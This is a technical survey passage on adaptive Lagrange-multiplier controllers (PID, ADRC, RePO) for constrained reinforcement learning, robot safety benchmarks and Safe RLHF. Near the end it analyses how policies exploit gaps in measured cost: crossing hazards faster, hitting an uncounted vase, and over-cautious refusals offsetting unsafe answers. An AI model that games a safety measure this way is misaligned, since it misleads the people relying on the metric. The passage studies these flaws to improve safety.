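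If a is positive, the swings fade, and if α is also below a²/4, there are none. One way to prevent them is therefore to make the multiplier adapt slowly enough, but the policy can then break the limit for a long time before the penalty takes full effect.

### Proportional and derivative terms

A proportional term makes λ respond to the current excess as well as to the running total. In the equations, λ̇ becomes αg + βġ, and since ġ = ∇gᵀẋ, the motion becomes

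ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0.

For any direction of motion v, the new matrix adds friction of β(∇g·v)², which is never negative. It resists only motion that changes the cost, so the policy can still move toward higher reward at the same cost. In the one-parameter case, the friction rises from a to a + β. Even with a = 0, setting β to 2√α stops the oscillation.

A derivative term makes λ respond to how fast the cost is changing. With B = I + γ∇g∇gᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and γ the strength of the term, the equation is

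ẍ + B⁻¹Aẋ + (αg + γẋᵀ∇²gẋ)B⁻¹∇g = 0.

With one parameter this reduces to (1 + γ)ẍ + aẋ + αx = 0, as if the weight on the spring were heavier. For a policy that starts at the limit with no penalty and no friction, a γ of 3 halves the height of the first overshoot but doubles the length of the cycle. The derivative term therefore slows the approach to the limit, while the proportional term damps the oscillation. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability.

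Their full PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule repeats these steps in every round:

- Δ = J_C − d
- ∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)
- I ← max(0, I + Δ)
- λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here I is the running total. The derivative part acts only when the cost is rising, so it never slows a fall in cost. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the ordinary rule. The integral part is needed because the other two parts vanish once the cost is steady at the limit, so without it only a lasting violation could keep λ above zero. Stooke and colleagues also divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't cause huge changes to the policy. In simulated robot tasks, the proportional term removed most of the swings. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the method adds more settings to tune.

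The same analysis explains why momentum, a popular way to speed up training by carrying part of each update into the next, backfires here. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary positive momentum on the multiplier is equivalent to a proportional term with a negative coefficient, so it raises λ more when the violation is shrinking and less when it is growing.

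They also measured how much overshoot can reduce accuracy, using an image classifier trained to keep at most 30% of the connections in each layer active. With the standard update, the layers ended between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below this limit. With a proportional term added, they ended between 1.7 points below it and 0.1 above it, and accuracy on new images rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. Overshoot like this is easy to overlook because a layer far below its limit still satisfies the constraint.

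An older alternative adds a penalty on the square of the excess to the objective. Stooke and colleagues show that this provides the same damping, but also adds a curvature term that may counteract it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a penalty to compensate for multipliers that update late, in a method that gives each situation its own multiplier.

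### Windup, delay and noise

Suppose the optimizer in the two-action example reacts to the value λ had 20 steps earlier. When λ passes 0.2, the optimizer keeps taking the risky action for another 20 steps, and λ climbs to 1.84, about nine times the value needed. λ then takes about 80 safe steps to come back down. The system settles into a repeating cycle of 23 risky steps followed by about 100 safe ones.

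Engineers call this build-up integral windup. The average cost in this cycle is about 1.8, so the system still complies, with a little to spare. The small margin exists because λ can't go below zero, so the last few safe steps of each cycle don't allow more risky steps later.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) encountered windup in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* when the limit was tight and the starting policy was unsafe. Ordinary PID control still oscillated in their tests. They replaced the running total with a weighted average, I ← I + w(Δ − I), which can't grow beyond the largest recent excess. But the average also fades to zero when the excess does, so the controller loses the only term that could hold the cost at the limit without a lasting violation.

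Two recent proposals keep a memory but change what goes into it. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) computes the penalty to apply, with a floor at zero, then updates the memory by the difference between that penalty and the memory's current value, instead of by the raw violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows a controller that estimates the combined disturbance acting on the cost and compensates for it. The paper treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases of the same form.

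Noise causes the opposite difficulty, because a running total smooths out random errors in the measured cost, while a proportional term passes them straight to λ and a derivative term, which compares two noisy numbers, can make them worse. When Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates across ten groups defined by race and gender, the multipliers were unstable with a plain proportional term. When the term used a long moving average of the violations instead, training was stable and accuracy reached 92.4%, against 89% for the standard update. The largest remaining gap was about 1.7% with either method, compared with 20% without the constraint.

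Averaging introduces a delay because it includes older measurements, and that delay contributes to the oscillation. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms, computed the derivative over a gap of 15 rounds, and tuned the controller by hand.

### Leaving the controller on

No amount of damping helps in the original example, where the optimizer reacts instantly, because no fixed multiplier singles out the required mixture. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' problem, in which an agent must divide its time among regions, also has no such multiplier.

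Their remedy makes the multiplier λ part of the state, the information the policy uses to choose actions. The policy trains with many different values of λ and learns the best behaviour for each. The update rule runs only once the system is in use. After each short period, it compares what the agent did with the requirement and adjusts λ, so λ records how far the agent has fallen behind. The policy then switches to the behaviour it learned for the new value.

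They proved that the agent's actual history meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size and B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss its target. The proof needs bounded rewards, a policy that meets every requirement with room to spare, and unbiased measurements. In the two-action example, η is 0.01 and B is 8, so the guaranteed reward is 1.4 − 0.32 = 1.08, though the cycle earns the full 1.4.

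Because the policy has already learned what to do at each value of λ, it can switch at once, whereas an ordinary method has to relearn. In one run of the region problem, λ passed its threshold after about 382,000 rounds, but the behaviour didn't change until about 390,000, and the shortfall kept growing in the meantime. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs of the new method met their requirements over 200,000 steps.

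*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* replaces the multiplier with a running balance of the constraint, which it adds to the state. The penalty at each step is the change in a function of that balance, so the penalties over a run add up to the difference between the function's first and last values.

Both approaches limit an average over time and guarantee little about any particular moment, so a patient who arrives on the fifth step of the cycle gets the risky treatment. The guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also requires the controller to keep updating λ. If someone freezes λ and deploys the policy, the result is one of the all-or-nothing policies.

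### Making the final policy converge

Another solution is to change the problem so that the optimizer prefers a mixture. Entropy regularization adds a bonus, of strength τ, for choosing actions unpredictably. In the two-action example, the optimizer then takes the risky action with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(2 − 10λ)/τ)),

which falls smoothly as λ rises. With τ = 0.5 and the same K and starting point as before, the cost falls steadily from 9.8 to 2 and stays there. The final policy takes the risky action 20% of the time, at a λ of about 0.27. With τ = 0.05, p reacts so sharply to λ that the swings return unless K is below about 0.006. The smaller the bonus, the slower the multiplier has to be.

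*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding and Zhang, 2023) gave the first proof with an explicit rate that the policy itself converges when policy and multiplier update together. One of its two methods uses an entropy bonus, and the other uses the optimistic gradient method. Sohrabi and colleagues show that the optimistic gradient method amounts to a proportional-integral rule when applied to the multiplier.

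Müller and colleagues extended the entropy approach to several constraints and to an agent that has to learn how its world works. They also shrink λ slightly in each round, which helps it settle but introduces a bias. In the example with τ = 0.5, the cost would settle at about 2.13 instead of 2. The bias disappears only as τ goes to zero, which slows convergence. Their proof guarantees an error below ε only after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε¹⁰.

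They proved that, for an agent that learns as it goes, the strong violation over N episodes grows no faster than N^0.93. The share of episodes with a violation above any given size therefore goes to zero, which no earlier guarantee for this family of methods had established. But the bound on the average violation falls so slowly that cutting it to a tenth takes about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. Their simulations did much better than the bound, with settings they chose by trial. No method can guarantee safety in every episode without further assumptions, because an agent that knows nothing about its world can't tell that an action is unsafe before trying it.

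*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced the growth to √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so a tenfold cut takes about 100 times as many episodes. Surprisingly, its multiplier jumps between two values. It is zero when the estimated cost is within the limit and a large fixed number when it isn't. The method works because the policy updates are cautious enough to handle a penalty that switches on and off, but it requires knowing beforehand how much slack the safest policy has.

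The multiplier jumps between extremes because, with the policy held fixed, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and its lowest point is at one end of λ's range. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and point out that an entropy bonus on the policy doesn't remove it. They change the multiplier's objective instead, and report that their method met its average-cost budget in all six settings they tried.

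The strongest results on the final policy so far come from Lu and colleagues, in October 2026. Several earlier proofs assume that every situation has some chance of being the starting one, which is seldom true of real tasks. Lu and colleagues drop that assumption. The number of rounds their method needs grows as about 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes roughly 11 times as many rounds. The factor is about 1,000 in the proof by Müller and colleagues, which covers the somewhat different case of episodes with a fixed length. On a two-action problem much like the one here, the standard method oscillated and theirs converged. The proofs cover policies stored as tables and a simple class of policies built from fixed features, but not the deep networks that engineers train.

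### A controller for fair rankings

The same theory applies to controllers that correct a system's outputs without retraining it. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news site with ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning articles. If 51% of readers want only the right-leaning articles and 49% want only the left-leaning ones, sorting by average relevance puts all ten right-leaning articles on top. A difference of two percentage points in relevance then produces a large difference in exposure, the chance that a reader looks at an article.

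Their controller, FairCo, aims to give each group exposure in proportion to its merit, which they define as its average relevance. It sorts articles by

estimated relevance + λ × error,

where the error is zero for the group with the most exposure per unit of merit so far. For any other group it is that group's average shortfall multiplied by the number of rankings already shown. Here λ is a fixed setting and not a learned price. Morik and colleagues call FairCo a proportional controller, but an average multiplied by the number of steps is a running total, so FairCo applies integral control to the shortfall in each ranking.

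They proved that the average disparity in exposure falls to zero in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is now the number of rankings, for any positive λ and however unfair the past has been. The case of two groups shows why. Relevance lies between 0 and 1, so once λ times the accumulated shortfall exceeds 1, every article in the neglected group ranks above every article in the other. The shortfall then stops growing, so its average over a growing number of rankings goes to zero. With λ = 0.01, the value they used throughout, this happens at an accumulated shortfall of 100, which is 0.0001 per ranking over a million rankings. A higher λ corrects sooner but can make the rankings oscillate.

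The proof requires that the merit estimates have settled and that placing one group entirely above another gives the higher group at least as much exposure per unit of merit as the lower one. The second condition fails when readers look at nearly everything, because a group with little merit then gets more than its share of exposure even at the bottom of the page, and no reordering can fix that.

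In simulations with 30 articles, FairCo greatly reduced unfairness with only a small loss in ranking quality. It also recovered when the first readers all leaned right and the next block all leaned left. In these tests, FairCo adjusted rankings to equalize clicks relative to merit, whereas the theorem covers only exposure. Because FairCo works on a running total, a group ranked low all morning can make up its shortfall at night, when different people may be reading.

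## Experiments on constrained reinforcement learning benchmarks

Researchers have tested adaptive penalties most thoroughly on simulated robots. In a simulator, they can repeat a training run with a different controller and change nothing else.

### Robots, goals and hazards

Many of these tests derive from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which slides around a flat floor; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs with twelve joints. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a marked spot (Goal), pressing a highlighted button (Button) and pushing a box to a marked spot (Push). The robot earns a little reward for getting closer and a lot for finishing, after which a new target appears. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

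The floor also contains things to avoid. Hazards are painted circles that the robot can drive through, vases are fragile objects, pillars are fixed, and gremlins move around. In the Button tasks, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. The cost of a step is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Level 1 tasks have some of these obstacles, and level 2 tasks have many more. There are 18 constrained environments in all. The simulator rearranges the floor at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorizing a route.

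*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on newer software and added two robots, a racing car and a four-legged "ant". It also added tasks such as running in a circle between walls and moving fast for reward under a speed limit. Its tests use the customary limit, a cost of 25 per episode, so a compliant robot can do something unsafe on one step in forty of a 1,000-step task. The limit is far from trivial, because robots trained without it had costs 1.3 to 33 times as high on the navigation tasks.

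### Constrained policy optimization

Before Safety Gym, the leading alternative to an adaptive penalty was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and others introduced in 2017. At each update, CPO searches only policies close to the current one and estimates how reward and cost would change. It then calculates the penalty that gives the best step within the limit, without carrying over a multiplier from the previous update. In theory, every policy during training nearly satisfies the constraint.

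Ray and colleagues compared CPO with the penalty method on all 18 environments. They combined the penalty with two standard learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which both limit how much a policy can change in one update. They expressed each result as a fraction of PPO's result without the constraint.

CPO kept 78% of the reward but also 59% of the cost above the limit. With the adaptive penalty, PPO kept only 24% of the reward and TRPO 33%, but their excess cost fell to 2.6% and 1.8%. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that keeps it, so they rank CPO clearly below the other two. The result is more credible because one of those colleagues, Achiam, had helped to develop CPO.

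A likely explanation is that CPO relies on local approximations. If these underestimate the cost of a step, CPO can make the same mistake in the next round because it keeps no record of earlier violations. A multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is too high, whatever the cause. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark with a wider range of robots, found the same ranking. Penalty methods were the safest overall, while CPO-type methods kept their reward by giving up safety, especially with complicated robots. With the penalty, however, robot arms had trouble learning the task at all.

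Ray and colleagues also proposed judging the whole training run by its cost rate, the total cost divided by the total number of steps. They admit that a run with large swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one. For example, episodes that alternate between a cost of 50 and a cost of 0 would pass as easily as episodes that all cost 25.

### The experiments of Stooke and colleagues

Stooke and colleagues, who added proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier update in 2020, avoided this drawback by using the strong measure of violation. It adds up, over all rounds of training, only the amounts by which the average cost per episode exceeded the limit. Each round still averaged over about 13 episodes' worth of steps, so the measure could not detect low-cost episodes offsetting high-cost ones within a round.

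The main comparison used four tasks: Goal with the Point robot at level 1 (limit 25), Button with Car at level 1 (limit 50), Goal with Doggo at level 2 (limit 50) and Button with Doggo at level 1 (limit 200). A further experiment trained Doggo on the Button task with limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. A limit of 200 lets the robot behave unsafely for a fifth of the episode, so this experiment is better evidence of whether training can hold a number steady than of whether it can make a robot safe.

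With the ordinary update, the cost overshot or oscillated in most environments. Stooke and colleagues varied the integral gain K_I from 0.0001 to 0.1. As K_I rose, the swings became smaller and faster and finally disappeared, but the reward fell.

One experiment compared integral gains (K_I) of 0.1 and 0.001 on the Doggo Button task. The share of each update that goes to reducing cost instead of raising reward is λ/(1 + λ). With the higher gain, this share jumped between its extremes from one round to the next, and in some rounds the robot learned almost nothing except how to avoid cost. The average cost looked excellent because the controller reacted sharply to every noisy measurement.

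A proportional term removed most of the swings without this side effect. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, the share stayed fairly steady and the robot could learn its task in every round. For nearly all values of K_I below 0.1, total violations were lower than with the old rule, and the reward stayed high over most of that range. Above 0.1, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On the Doggo Goal task, the new rule achieved combinations of high reward and low violation that no setting of the old rule had achieved.

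Stooke and colleagues also found that the controller's behavior depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct multiplier λ ten times as large, so a controller with the same gains takes longer to reach it. When they multiplied or divided rewards by ten, the training curves changed dramatically. When they also rescaled the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part at λ = 1, the curves nearly coincided.

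These were the best results on Safety Gym in 2020. They showed that damping can work with well-chosen gains, but not that anyone can choose such gains for a new task without trial and error.

### Later comparisons

Ji and colleagues included the PID rule among the 16 algorithms they tested. They conclude that it reduces oscillation, and during training it did spend less time far above the limit than the ordinary multiplier. But in their performance results with PPO as the learning algorithm, the PID rule was over the limit on 11 of the 20 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for the ordinary multiplier and 12 for CPO. Reducing oscillation during training evidently doesn't guarantee that the final policy stays within the limit.

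The choice of learning algorithm mattered as much as the choice of controller. When the ordinary multiplier was combined with TRPO instead of PPO, the cost was over the limit on 12 of the 20 tasks. Results also differed between implementations of the same method. On the Goal task with the Point robot, Ji and colleagues measured a cost of 1.5 times the limit with their own implementation of PPO and the ordinary multiplier, and 0.77 times the limit with an older one. They used only a few training runs per task, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

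A robot could also comply because it had hardly learned its task. On Goal with Doggo, the robot trained with the ordinary multiplier had no cost and 5% of the unconstrained reward, while the PID robot had no cost and no reward. A robot that stands still satisfies every limit in the benchmark, so a cost figure means little without the reward.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) tests the multiplier itself more systematically. The first version compared the ordinary multiplier update with a proportional-integral one on four level 1 tasks with the Point robot. It measured how much of the remaining training each method spent over the limit of 25 after first reaching it.

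| Task | Time over the limit, ordinary | Time over the limit, proportional-integral | Best compliant reward, ordinary | Best compliant reward, proportional-integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached the limit | 18.76 | none |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

The proportional-integral rule gave a steadier multiplier on every task, but it reduced violations on only two of them.

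A longer version, from March 2026, covers eight tasks and 2,480 training runs. Spoor and colleagues trained robots at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 and plotted the best reward they could obtain at each level of cost on each task. They then compared the ordinary rule, the proportional-integral rule and the best fixed λ at two limits per task, with ten runs of 35 million steps for each combination. No rule was consistently best. The ranking changed between tasks and between limits on the same task, because loosening a limit sometimes raises the achievable reward a lot and sometimes barely changes it. A benchmark that reports a single limit can therefore favour one method by accident. Individual runs could also exceed the limit even when the average over all ten met it.

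The study is weaker evidence about PID control, because it tried only one set of gains. Both K_P and K_I were 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues had set K_P to 0.25 or 1. With K_I at 0.0001, a steady excess of 25 adds only 0.0025 to the integral term in each round of 20,000 steps, so raising λ by 1 through this term takes 400 rounds, or 8 million steps. The ordinary rule had a step size of 0.035, 350 times the integral gain. Such a slow controller would look very stable and could easily fail to reach the limit, as happened on the Goal task. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that the interaction between the gains remains unexplored, but their results do support the narrower conclusion that PID control needs tuning.

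They also noticed that, on the first four tasks, reward rose almost linearly with cost. An exactly linear relationship would produce the same tie as in the two-action example, so a nearly linear one would help explain why their results were so sensitive to λ.

On Circle and Goal the ordinary rule matched the best fixed λ, and on Button and Push it earned more reward. It was less cautious during training, when the robot first broke the limit as it learned to collect reward, and the rising penalty then pushed its cost back down. Spoor and colleagues point out that an engineer can take advantage of this by deploying the best policy seen during training. But if the engineer picks the highest reward among policies whose measured cost was under the limit, the choice will favour policies whose measured cost was low by chance, so the engineer should measure their cost again on new episodes.

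All of these experiments combine every kind of unsafe contact into a single constraint. In October 2026, *LOCU* tested PID control with several constraints at once, each with its own multiplier. A policy update that reduces one cost can raise another, so the controllers interfere with each other. Only a narrow range of the tested settings, around a K_I of 0.001, kept the costs reasonably steady at their limits. The robustness that Stooke and colleagues found with one constraint may therefore not hold for a system with several, such as separate limits on different kinds of harm.

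### Active disturbance rejection control

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (January 2026) makes the strongest claims for a new controller. The controller uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates outside influences on the cost and cancels them. It also replaces the fixed limit d with a moving target r, which starts at the robot's current cost and decreases smoothly to d.

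With x for the measured cost, the complete rule is

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)(x − r) + ωk₁∫(x − r)dt + (k₂ + ω)(ẋ − ṙ) − r̈.

The constants k₁ and k₂ are settings, and ω determines how quickly the estimate of outside influences adapts. The first three terms apply proportional, integral and derivative control to the gap between cost and target. Once r has settled at d, its rates of change are zero and the rule is PID control, except that all three gains depend on ω. The algorithm calculates a minimum safe value for ω as training proceeds.

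The tests combined ADRC, PID and the ordinary update with four learning algorithms on two tasks, pushing a box with Car and reaching a goal with the racing car. ADRC had the lowest violation rate and the lowest average cost during training in all eight combinations of algorithm and task, but the gain varied widely. With TRPO on the racing car task, the violation rate was 64% with the ordinary update, 49% with PID and 34% with ADRC. With TD3 on the same task, the three rates were 75%, 73% and 71%. In four of the eight combinations, the average cost over training with ADRC was still above 25.

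The moving target seems to account for much of the improvement. On the racing car task with PPO, the violation rate was 79% with PID and 33% with the full method. Removing the moving target raised the rate to 65%, and removing the adaptive ω raised it to 54%.

ADRC still needed tuning. It beat PID at every setting tested, but its violation rate on that task was 20% when k₁ was 0.01 and 70% when k₁ was 1. Changing the speed of the moving target varied the rate between 33% and 63%. All the experiments were in simulation, and it is still unknown how far ADRC would beat a PID controller that an expert had tuned for each task.

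### The spread of costs beneath the average

The same ADRC experiments include a small test of finished policies on a swimming robot with a speed limit. With PID control, PPO had an average cost of 22.4 and a violation rate of 28%, while TRPO had a slightly lower average cost, 21.3, but a higher violation rate, 38%. Both averages are below the customary cost limit of 25. With ADRC instead of PID, the violation rate fell to 14% for PPO and 12% for TRPO, and the average cost fell to 16.8 and 19.0 respectively. Part of the reduction in violations came from staying further below the cost limit. TRPO also earned more reward with ADRC than with PID, 36.3 against 28.7, so its improvement in safety did not come only from doing less.

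*Saute RL* (2022) reports costs further into the tail. In its method, the robot tracks its remaining safety budget. The comparison on a Goal task with Car gives the average cost per episode and two quantiles. A 99% quantile of 83, for example, means that one episode in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more.

| Method | Task reward | Average cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
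| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with ordinary multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR limit | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Safety budget in the state | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID controller reduced the average cost by 31% compared with no constraint, but the 99% quantile of cost rose from 68 to 83. The worst tenth of episodes accounted for at least a third of its total cost. An operator who saw only the average would have ranked PID the safest of the three methods that limit expected cost, although its worst episodes were the most dangerous in the table.

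These figures come from training data, so they mix early policies with late ones. Some of the high-cost episodes may date from before the penalty took effect, and a fully trained PID policy might have a shorter tail. The comparison also covers only one task and was meant to promote a rival method. Still, the average and the tail clearly moved in opposite directions in this case.

Under the CVaR limit, which constrains the average cost of the worst hundredth of episodes, at least nine episodes in ten had no cost, and the average cost was about 1. The worst episodes improved much less even though the method targeted them, and the 99% quantile was still 39. This is probably because the method had little data to learn from, since only one episode in a hundred was relevant.

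The safety budget did best, with a reward only 5% below the unconstrained one. Its quantiles are all zero but its average cost is 0.22, so at most one episode in a hundred had any cost, and those episodes must have averaged 22 or more. Quantiles can hide rare bad episodes just as an average can, though here they were much rarer. Both methods had far lower costs than those that limit expected cost, with a modest loss of reward. This suggests that the choice of constraint caused the offsetting and that the task did not require it.

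Most comparisons still don't report such figures, and the budgets that Yu and colleagues met in November 2026 were for mean cost.

### When the limit or the surroundings change

Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit in the middle of training, from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps on the Goal task with the Point robot, and from 50 to 100 on the Button task with the Car robot. This let the robot take more risks. Without a derivative term, its cost rose quickly and tended to overshoot the new limit. With the term, cost rose more gradually and overshot less, which gives people monitoring a system more time to notice a problem. Tightening the limit would be a harder test of safety, because the policy would immediately be in violation.

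A finished policy with a frozen multiplier can't respond to a new limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the multiplier after deployment, in a model that adapts to its recent experience without changing its weights. The tests include Point and Car Goal tasks with budgets of up to 50 per episode. On the training tasks in the navigation and speed-limit environments, the multiplier peaked within three episodes at between a quarter and a half of its permitted maximum, then declined slowly. This adjustment is much faster than retraining, which takes millions of steps.

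The researchers set the maximum multiplier by trying eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 and taking the largest one up to which the model kept more than 75% of its unpenalized reward. This gave 10 for Car and 30 for Point. The cap prevents the model from giving up on its task, but it also means that the penalty can't rise further if the cap is too low to meet the budget. How strictly the controller can enforce safety therefore depends on how much reward the researchers chose to preserve.

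Changes in the surroundings are harder to study with these benchmarks. Safety Gym randomizes its layouts, so a robot must cope with floors it has not seen, but the new layouts come from the same distribution as the old ones, with the same obstacles at the same density. Good results are therefore little evidence of how a robot trained among vases would behave among people. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to real safety-critical applications, and they list tests on physical robots as future work.

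### What the simulator counts

These experiments give good evidence on stability. They show that an ordinary multiplier often oscillates, that better controllers can reduce the swings, and that no controller has yet done so reliably on every task without tuning. They can also reveal offsetting when researchers publish each episode's cost instead of the average.

The simulator applies its definition of cost exactly, but the definition is crude. A step has a cost of 1 whether the robot grazes a vase or smashes into it. Twenty-five one-step contacts with hazards have the same total cost as one stay of 25 steps. A robot that crosses a hazard at twice the speed incurs half the cost because it spends half as many steps inside, though driving faster through a dangerous area would hardly make a real robot safer. And because the cost of a step can't exceed 1, a robot already inside a hazard can hit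 a vase without adding to the cost.

Ray and colleagues discuss a general version of this concern. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that someone still has to write the cost function, and that mistakes in it can produce unsafe agents, so the method only moves the problem from the reward to the constraint. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions, like rewards, can be learned from human judgements, and they conjecture that a rule against striking people would carry over from one job to another more easily than a description of the job. Safety Gym can't test either claim, because its designers wrote all the costs by hand and the costs are correct by definition.

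The benchmark does allow a small test of displacement. The level 1 Goal tasks include one vase that the robot can hit without adding to the measured cost, and the level 1 Push tasks include one such pillar. If robots trained under a tight limit on hazards hit the free vase more often than unconstrained robots do, the constraint has moved some of the damage to an object outside the measurement. Fewer hits would mean that the robots have learned to be more cautious in general. The simulator can record these contacts as easily as any others, but the standard measures of reward, cost and cost rate don't include them.

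## Language models trained to an average safety limit or a target mix

Researchers who want to limit harm in a language model's answers train a second model to score it, and then limit the average score. They need the second model because harmful sentences can't be counted directly, as collisions can in a simulator.

### Safe RLHF

A chatbot begins as a model that predicts the next word of a text and then learns to imitate good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the score. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. To keep the text fluent,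 training also penalizes the chatbot for drifting from the starting model, in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

A single score for an answer has to cover everything people want from it, and those wants can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful but less harmless than a refusal. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

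Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. They also trained the cost model on the safety labels, to push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. They wanted every answer to score zero or less, but considered this too difficult for reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They enforced the limit with a multiplier λ, which they updated from a moving average of recent costs.

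Researchers applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. The improvement can't be attributed to the adaptive multiplier alone, because each round also used new labelled answers and new reward and cost models. From the second round on, the researchers also added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model.

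Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well as the adaptive multiplier. This is slightly surprising, because with a KL penalty in the objective, each weight has a single best model, so a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier should in theory do equally well. Either the seven values missed the right multiplier or changing the weight during training helps. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later used the same kind of multiplier for models that handle images as well as text.

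### Safety compensation

In Peng and colleagues' two-prompt example of safety compensation, a cost of −10 offset a cost of +5. Scores as low as −10 are possible because the cost model learns from comparisons that push two answers' scores apart, even when both answers are safe, and the safer answer's score has no lower limit. A flat refusal can therefore score much lower than an ordinary harmless answer and offset more unsafe output.

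To see whether such offsetting happens in training, Peng and colleagues chose three sets of prompts for Alpaca-7B. The model's average cost was above the limit on one set, close to it on another and below it on the third, even though nearly half of its answers to the third set were unsafe. They trained the model five times on each set. Under the average limit, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training, at best a modest improvement on nearly half.

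Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), counts a negative cost as zero. It maximizes

average reward − λ × average of max(C, 0) − KL charge,

where C is the cost of an answer. An average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are zero, so a limit of zero on this average amounts to a limit on every answer. It also leaves no room for slack, so Slater's condition fails and the usual argument for a multiplier that settles at the right price no longer applies. RePO's λ can only rise, by an amount proportional to the remaining violations, until it reaches a cap.

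In practice, the algorithm splits each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It trains the model for helpfulness alone on the safe ones, and for helpfulness minus λ times cost on the unsafe ones. In the three-set experiment, with only a few unsafe answers left per batch, RePO did much better than the average limit. The main comparison also included SACPO, which tunes a model for helpfulness and for safety in separate steps.

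| Starting model | Training | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | instruction tuning only | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
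| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 below the limit of zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe. The optimizer in the two-action example uses its whole allowance, but this model left most of its allowance unused. One reason may be that Peng and colleagues never let λ fall below 1 in that run, so harm was penalized even when the average was well below the limit. Very cautious answers still offset the unsafe ones, earning several times the credit needed to do so.

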